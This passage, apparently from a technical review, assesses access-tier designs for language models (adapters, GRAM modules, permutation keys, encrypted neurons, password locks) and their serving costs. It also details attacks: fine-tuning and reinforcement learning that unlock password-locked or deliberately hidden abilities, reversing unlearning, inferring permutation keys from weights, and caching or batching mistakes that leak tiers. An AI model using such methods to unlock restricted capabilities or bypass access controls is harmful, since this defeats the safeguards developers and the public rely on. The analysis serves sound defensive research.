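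*Locket* suggests that software like vLLM could choose adapters for each query. This should be possible without changing the method, because the sum of two low-rank corrections is also low-rank. Two rank-16 adapters combine into one of rank 32 at most, even after the scaling that prevents excessive refusals. A developer could therefore prepare one adapter for each combination of locked features, or 15 adapters for four features, and let vLLM batch them normally.

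### Memory for expert modules

GRAM's modules also work by addition, so users with different permissions could share the core and add only their own modules. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module adds 10% to the feed-forward weights, so all four add 40%, or about 197 million. Holding all four takes about 0.4 GB of server memory, but a user with one permission runs only one module. Storing a separate filtered model for each of the five permission profiles that Roland and colleagues compared would take five times the memory of the original model.

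A server would still need software that switches modules on for some requests in a batch and off for others. Mixture-of-experts servers already do something similar when they send tokens in the same batch to different experts, but Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort.

FlexOlmo's modules raise GPU memory use from 14 GB for the public model to 74 GB for the complete one, which nearly fills an 80 GB H100 before the server stores any KV caches. Computation grows more slowly because each token uses only four of the eight experts. A smaller version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much computation per token as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores stopped improving beyond four active experts, so adding data owners need not increase the computation per token.

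Batching saves less memory traffic here because the GPU has to read every expert that any token in the batch uses. A single token uses four of the eight experts in a layer, but a large batch will probably use all eight. An expert that only a few authorised users need also occupies memory when nobody is using it, unless the provider loads it on request or keeps it on a separate server.

### Rewriting the weights with a permutation key

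A Tiered Language Model needs no extra weights, but El Feghali and colleagues apply a key by copying the selected neurons and attention heads and writing them into their new positions. They timed this on an H100:

| Model parameters | Time to apply the key |
|---|---|
| 180 million | 0.96 ms |
| 650 million | 1.6 ms |
| 1 billion | 3.0 ms |
| 30 billion | 40.9 ms |

Even 41 ms is negligible for an organisation that applies the key once, when it starts the server. But when public and authorised users share a GPU, the two tiers have to take turns. In the toy network used earlier to explain permutation keys, layer 1 contains neurons A and B for the public, but A and C for someone with the key. The weights in memory can have only one of these arrangements at a time, and an ordinary batch runs every request through the same arrangement.

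Suppose a decoding step of the 30-billion-parameter model takes 30 ms. If the server switched after every step, a round of two steps and two rewrites would take 142 ms, with 58% of that time spent rewriting. Running 20 steps before each switch would cut this share to about 6%, but users in each tier would see their text stop for about 0.7 seconds at a time. Even if rewriting took no time, each tier would run for only half of the steps. The provider could instead keep both arrangements in memory, but that would take as much space as two separate models.

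El Feghali and colleagues propose a solution but have not built it. The server would leave the weights in place and represent each key as an index map, a small table listing the location of each neuron and attention head. To run layer 1 in the toy network, the GPU would look up B for public requests and C for authorised ones. The server would switch tiers by choosing a different table, and it could group requests by key within one batch.

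This would make a permutation key behave much like an adapter. A feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so the server could process the unmoved neurons for all tiers together and the moved ones separately for each tier. Doing this would require a specialised kernel similar to Punica's. The separate part would be about 5% of the weights, compared with 1% for the adapter that learned Spanish equally well. Looking up scattered neurons could also slow the GPU, which reads data fastest when it is stored together.

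### Are adapters a burden?

El Feghali and colleagues argue that adapters add serving overhead because the system has to load, schedule and batch modules of different sizes. They hope to avoid this overhead by representing tiers as arrangements of one checkpoint. The slowdown with 128 adapters supports their concern, as does the new kernel that vLLM's developers had to write for mixture-of-experts models.

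For a handful of tiers, however, adapters currently seem the better choice. A developer can give all the adapters the same rank, keep them in GPU memory and use free software that already processes users of different adapters in one batch. Users with different permutation keys can't yet share a batch, and the proposed index map would need much of the same software. An organisation that serves only one tier gains little speed from either design, since it can merge an adapter into the weights or apply a key once and then run an ordinary model.

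### Keeping the tiers apart

Sharing a server creates new ways for access control to fail, even if the model works perfectly. A request to Punica contains the name of an adapter and the prompt. If a provider accepted the adapter name from the user without checking it, anyone who guessed the cardiology adapter's name could use that adapter. The server has to set the name itself, based on the user's account.

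A mistake with a permutation key could affect many more people than a wrong adapter name, which affects one request, because the key changes the weights for everyone in the batch. If the server fails to remove the key after an authorised batch, the next public batch runs on the private configuration. Applying the same key twice restores the original arrangement, so a single missed or repeated switch could also leave the server giving each tier the other's model until someone notices. A server can guard against these errors by recording which arrangement is in memory and checking it before every batch.

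Reusing the KV cache is a less obvious risk. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a hospital's standing instructions, so servers often save the keys and values for that text and reuse them in later requests. But the keys and values depend on the model's weights, including any adapter, as well as the text. Suppose a doctor and a visitor both begin a prompt with "Summarise the cardiac history of" and the same patient's name. If the server looks up saved results by text alone, the visitor's request could reuse keys and values computed with the cardiology adapter, which might carry information from the patient's record. In a system with blocking adapters, a customer's request could reuse keys and values computed without the blocking adapter, which might weaken the refusal.

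The server can include the adapter, set of modules or permutation key in the lookup, so that only requests using the same weights share saved results. Prompt credentials don't need this addition because they are already part of the text being matched. Two prompts with different credentials stop matching where the credentials differ, and results for the earlier tokens are safe to share because later tokens can't affect them.

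An auditor could look for these faults with Jayaraman and colleagues' test, submitting the same question once as a user with permission and once as a user without it. The auditor should run the test while both tiers are busy and use prompts that begin identically, because a mistake in batching or caching may never appear when requests are sent one at a time.

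## What holds when the weights are public

A provider can check accounts and keep its tiers apart only on its own servers, not on a checkpoint that someone has downloaded or stolen. A developer who releases a model can hold back an adapter, a module or a key, but a thief who breaks into a hosted system might find the restricted adapter stored beside the base model, or a private configuration already unlocked in GPU memory. Experiments on withheld parts and secret keys assume that the attacker doesn't have them, so a developer who worries about theft should store them separately.

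### Absent, encrypted or rearranged

The designs leave very different things in an outsider's hands:

| Design | What the outsider's copy contains | What the outsider still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt credential | The whole capability, which training has suppressed | Undo the suppression |
| Blocking adapter or reduced rank | The whole capability | Leave out the adapter, or use the full rank |
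| Withheld adapter or expert module | Only what the shared weights learned | Train the capability again |
| Encrypted neurons | The restricted neurons as unreadable bytes | Get the key, or train the capability again |
| Permutation key | Every weight, in the public order | Find the key, or train the capability again |

Withholding a module keeps the information in it out of the published weights. If a patient's record never influenced those weights, no analysis of them can recover it.

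An encrypted module looks like random bytes to anyone without the key. As long as the cipher is sound and the developer uses it properly, the module is about as useless to that person as a missing one. But the encrypted bytes stay in every copy of the file, so if the key leaks in ten years, anyone who kept a copy can decrypt the module.

A permutation key hides only the correct arrangement of the weights. An outsider can read every weight in a Tiered Language Model (TLM), including those that store the private knowledge, but doesn't know which blocks to swap. How well the key protects that knowledge depends on how much they can infer about the correct arrangement from the weights.

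### Password locks

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on four tasks: programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a page of code. In a sanity check, even fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance on two of the four tasks.

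Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. After 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, the model did as well on the other branches as if the demonstrations had covered all of mathematics. On MMLU the effect varied by subject. Demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others when Greenblatt and colleagues gave each subject its own password. This is a serious problem for access tiers, because a person with good examples from a harmless tier might use them to open a dangerous one. Demonstrations from a subject the developer had never locked were much less useful.

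Fine-tuning didn't always recover a model's full hidden ability. On code explanations, the unlocked model stayed well below its performance with the password. The researchers think it couldn't imitate the demonstrations well because its own best explanations came from a different kind of training. When they fine-tuned the locked model on answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate, it came very close to its full performance on every task. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B itself but often fell far short of their hidden ability, however many answers they saw. An outsider who wants expert virology from a locked model may therefore need some expert answers to train it on.

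An outsider who can't write good answers may still be able to recognise them, which is enough to use reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes its successful answers more likely. After roughly 30,000 graded attempts, this method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did badly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few of the problems that there were almost no successful answers to reinforce. It also failed when the locked model had learned to produce random tokens.

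A lock that makes the model refuse, like the one in SudoLM, might block reinforcement learning in the same way, since a refusal contains no correct answer to reward. But it probably wouldn't withstand fine-tuning on demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training.

Locking a model from the start of training helps a little. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models that applied simple functions to lists of digits, models locked from scratch took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, but the number was still small.

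In a blog post about the research, Roger and Greenblatt warn that these results may overstate how easy it is to get an AI model to reveal abilities it is deliberately hiding. A password-locked model has been trained on examples of the good behaviour, which may make that behaviour easier to recover. This warning gives developers little reason to trust a password for access control, because they also have to train the model to give authorised users good answers. A developer could try to make the lock resist fine-tuning, which the researchers did not attempt.

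### A model without its module

For GRAM, Roland and colleagues removed the module for a restricted subject and ran their usual fine-tuning test. The attacker could train up to 200 times on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) of text on that subject.

In the 800-million-parameter models, GRAM and a base model without its LoRA adapter both resisted this attack about as well as data filtering did. Unlearning did much worse. The unlearning method was MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the restricted text. MaxEnt seemed to have removed the restricted subjects before the attack, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

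A smaller attack on the models trained on children's stories, with 128 sequences per topic, gives exact compute ratios:

| Method | Withheld topics before the attack | Withheld topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, module removed | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapter withheld | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.84 | 0.98 |

After the attack, the unlearned model predicted the withheld stories nearly as well as a model that had trained on them normally. The difference between GRAM and filtering is too small to mean anything. LoRA's lower scores don't show that it is safer, because its base model was also worse at ordinary stories (0.84, compared with 0.94 for GRAM).

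GRAM's resistance depends on how much the developer lets the core learn from restricted text. The ratio after the attack was 0.78 when the core never learned from that text directly. It rose to 0.97 when the core learned from every restricted batch, so removing the module achieved almost nothing. A developer who plans to publish the core therefore has a strong reason to limit this learning, even though the model will be slightly worse. Adding more restricted topics also weakened the protection, raising the ratio from about 0.71 with four topics to 0.84 with 20.

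The fine-tuning attack became less effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It restored much of the withheld capability in the smallest models but changed the score only slightly in the largest. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all showed this trend.

However, the attacker always got the same 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, while the larger models trained on far more data. The attacker's sequences equal about 22% of the virology text the 50-million-parameter model would have seen in ordinary training, but only about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Roland and colleagues expected the attack to weaken for this reason. The trend is still useful to a developer worried about attackers with little data, but it doesn't show that large models resist an attacker who collects more.

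To get this protection in an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the module from the published file, as Roland and colleagues suggest. If the module is only switched off, anyone who downloads the file can switch it back on.

### Encrypted neurons after a partial unlock

SecNeuron's encrypted model is useless without a key, so the more interesting attacker is a customer who can decrypt part of it. Wang and colleagues consider this attacker and assume full access to the weights. They call their capability limits certified, but their proof covers only the encrypted neurons, and the other neurons may still encode knowledge of the restricted task.

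There is some reason to expect that the neurons SecNeuron leaves open retain some health knowledge. GRAM directs restricted text towards a module during training, whereas SecNeuron selects neurons in a model that has already trained on everything. The open neurons also learned from health text, and learned to work with the locked ones. In this respect, a software company's partly decrypted model is more like an unlearned model than a filtered one, so a fine-tuning attack, which has not been tested, is a serious concern. Encrypting a GRAM module should avoid the problem, because a customer without the key would be in the same position as someone who never received the module.

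### Three tests on Tiered Language Models

El Feghali and colleagues attacked the small TLM whose keyed configuration had memorised 400 invented biographies. In one test, the attacker has half the biographies but no key, fine-tunes all the weights of the public configuration on those 200 people, and then tries to complete facts about the other 200. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on an ordinary model and on a TLM that had not been trained on any biographies.

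All three models learned the facts about the first 200 people within a few passes, but none recovered any facts about the other people, even after 100 passes. The comparison is well designed to show whether the hidden knowledge gives the attacker a head start, and here it gave none.

The choice of biographies limits what this test can show. Each person's facts are independent of everyone else's, so learning Alice's salary doesn't help an attacker work out Ben's. No two people share a profession, hobby or salary either, which makes a leak easy to recognise because an attacker would almost never guess these facts by luck. But it also means that the 200 professions the model learns in fine-tuning are all wrong for the remaining people. If the weights made the right profession only slightly more likely, the model could still give a wrong one every time, and the test would record no leak.

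A general capability has much more internal structure. A model trained on half of a collection of Spanish texts learns most of the grammar and vocabulary needed for the other half. Even without the key, a TLM with Spanish stored in its tier parameters might relearn the language from fewer examples than an ordinary model would need. El Feghali and colleagues trained both kinds of model but do not report testing this.

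El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result with password-locked models, where a few demonstrations opened the lock. But the experiments differ in more than the lock, since Greenblatt and colleagues were recovering skills, while El Feghali and colleagues were recovering separate facts. A fairer comparison would lock the same biographies behind a password and repeat the attack. If half the biographies then unlocked the rest, the TLM's result would be much more impressive.

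In another test, the attacker knows part of the key. The researchers applied a random share of the correct swaps and measured how many facts the model could complete, repeating this 100 times for each share from 5% to 100%. Accuracy stayed near zero up to 90% of the key, then rose steeply.

This is encouraging if part of a key leaks, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find a key by searching. Accuracy on biographies measures only whether a key works. A finer measurement might improve slightly with each correct swap, which would let an attacker find the key piece by piece. AES is designed so that a key with one wrong bit is as useless as a random one, but nobody has shown that permutation keys have a similar property.

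The remaining test looked for signs of the key in the weights. After private fine-tuning, many of the neurons that the key moves had smaller weights than the other neurons in the two-tier models. The attacker ranked neurons and attention heads by the size of their weights and picked the smallest. This attack scored an F1 of 0.54 on the biography model and 0.52 on the Spanish model.

F1 combines the share of the attacker's picks that were correct with the share of the tier's blocks the attacker found. Because the researchers told the attacker how many blocks to pick, the two shares are equal, and about 54% of the picks were correct. Random picks would score about 0.06 at most. The attacker also knew which weights move together as a block, which a real attacker might have to work out. In the model with three keys, the best F1 fell to 0.41. El Feghali and colleagues suggest that future training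 could keep the sizes of the two groups similar.

An attacker who identified every neuron and head that moves in the small TLM would still not know how to pair them. About 23,700 of the key's 47,900 bits would remain unknown, far too many to guess.

Large numbers like this rule out only blind guessing. In a newspaper cryptogram, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign the letters, yet people solve these puzzles by hand because common letters and words leave recognisable patterns. The weights of a TLM might also contain patterns that reveal the pairs. El Feghali and colleagues say that an attacker with a lot of computing power could search for the key systematically or combine several kinds of evidence. They did not try such an adaptive search, and they offer no proof of security.

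A developer could also accidentally reveal which weights belong to the tier. Private fine-tuning changes only those weights, so anyone who has the checkpoints from before and after it can identify them by comparing the two. The developer should therefore publish only the finished version and be careful about releasing updates that change only the private knowledge.

### Secret arrangements in on-device models

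Researchers have attacked secret permutations much more thoroughly in systems designed for some companies that want to run proprietary models on customers' phones and computers without letting the customers copy the weights. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the device, is usually too slow and has too little memory to run a whole language model. Many designs therefore run only the lighter steps there and send the large multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor, with the weights disguised.

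Undoing the obfuscation must take little computation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, point out that adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights well, but correcting the results would take as much work as the original multiplication, so using the graphics processor would gain nothing. Designers have mostly settled for shuffling the weights, rescaling them or masking part of the information.

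Zhou and colleagues showed that several of these designs, including three published at leading conferences in 2025, leave the protected model too similar to the public model from which the company fine-tuned it, even after shuffling and rescaling. With a copy of that public model and less than 1% of the original task data, they built close substitutes for protected models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

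ArrowCloak, one of the three designs, was a response to an earlier attack on shuffled weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports another way to break ArrowCloak, using low-rank structure that the design leaves exposed.

Secret permutations have also failed to stop model merging, in which people combine the weights of several fine-tuned models to get the skills of all of them. Some developers rearrange a model's weights so that it works normally alone but ruins any merged model. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reversed these changes in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*. In one experiment with eight image-recognition tasks, merged models averaged 67% accuracy without protection, 5% with it, and 66% after the attack. The attack works because fine-tuning changes the weights very little, so the protected model is still mostly the public model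 in a different order. An attacker can therefore use the public model as a guide to reverse the changes.

These attacks don't transfer directly to TLMs. In the on-device and merging designs, a public model closely resembles the secret arrangement. A TLM's developer trains both configurations from scratch and never publishes the keyed one, so an outsider has no similar model to compare it with. An outsider also never sees the keyed configuration running, whereas a phone's owner can watch the disguised model run.

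The lack of a public model doesn't guarantee security, however. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that earlier attacks typically needed one, then describes an attack that instead recovers the whole model by exploiting a protected system's repeated use of the same secret values. A TLM doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't exchange data with a protected area, but the example shows that a secret arrangement can fail in more than one way.

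The history of these designs may matter more to TLMs than any single attack. According to Zhou and colleagues, designers typically showed that a few obvious attacks failed and then declared their scheme secure. The evidence for TLMs is at a similar stage, although El Feghali and colleagues are more cautious about what it proves. Zhou and colleagues' own improved disguise reduced their attack to about the level of an attacker who can't see the weights, but they tested it only against that attack and do not claim that it is secure in general.

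### Copies made by authorised users

With all these designs, authorised users who run the model on their own computers end up with working weights. A TLM user can apply the key once and save the result as an ordinary checkpoint that no longer needs a key. A user with an adapter can merge it into the base model, and a SecNeuron user can save the decrypted neurons. Anyone who receives such a copy can use the restricted capability without a credential, and the copy keeps working even if a leaked key is replaced.

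Users with some permissions are also better placed to attack the permissions they lack. In a TLM with three tiers, a user in the second tier knows two of the three keys and can study the model in several arrangements. None of the extraction tests on TLMs covered such a user.

A trusted execution environment could in principle stop users from copying the weights, but the attacks on disguised weights show how difficult this is when the protected area can't hold the whole model. Some newer data-centre graphics processors, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, support this kind of protection. Zhou and colleagues excluded these processors from their study, so their results don't show whether the attack would work on them. An organisation with such hardware could run a restricted model without being able to read its weights, but most phones and home computers lack comparable hardware.

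Keeping the weights on the provider's server prevents this direct kind of copying, though not distillation.

### Learning the capability again

An outsider may not need the developer's restricted weights if the same knowledge is available elsewhere. Roland and colleagues took their virology papers from Europe PMC and their cybersecurity papers from arXiv, both public repositories. Each restricted subject made up about 0.25% of the training text, so an outsider who gathered all the virology papers could train the published model on them once with roughly 0.25% of the computation that pretraining took. The outsider would not have to repeat the training on English and general science, which took by far the most computation.

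This wouldn't necessarily restore the full capability, and Roland and colleagues did not measure how much text full restoration would take. The outsider also has to find suitable text and know how to train a large model. But if the capability is based on public sources, none of these designs can do more than require that time, money and skill.

An outsider can't download private information such as a hospital's records or a company's source code, so if none of it influenced the published weights, further training on other data won't recover it. With an encrypted module or a TLM, the private information is in the published file, so its safety depends on the cipher or on the permutation staying secret.

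How much the restriction helps also depends on what other developers publish. If another open-weight model of similar quality has the virology capability, an outsider can download that one instead.
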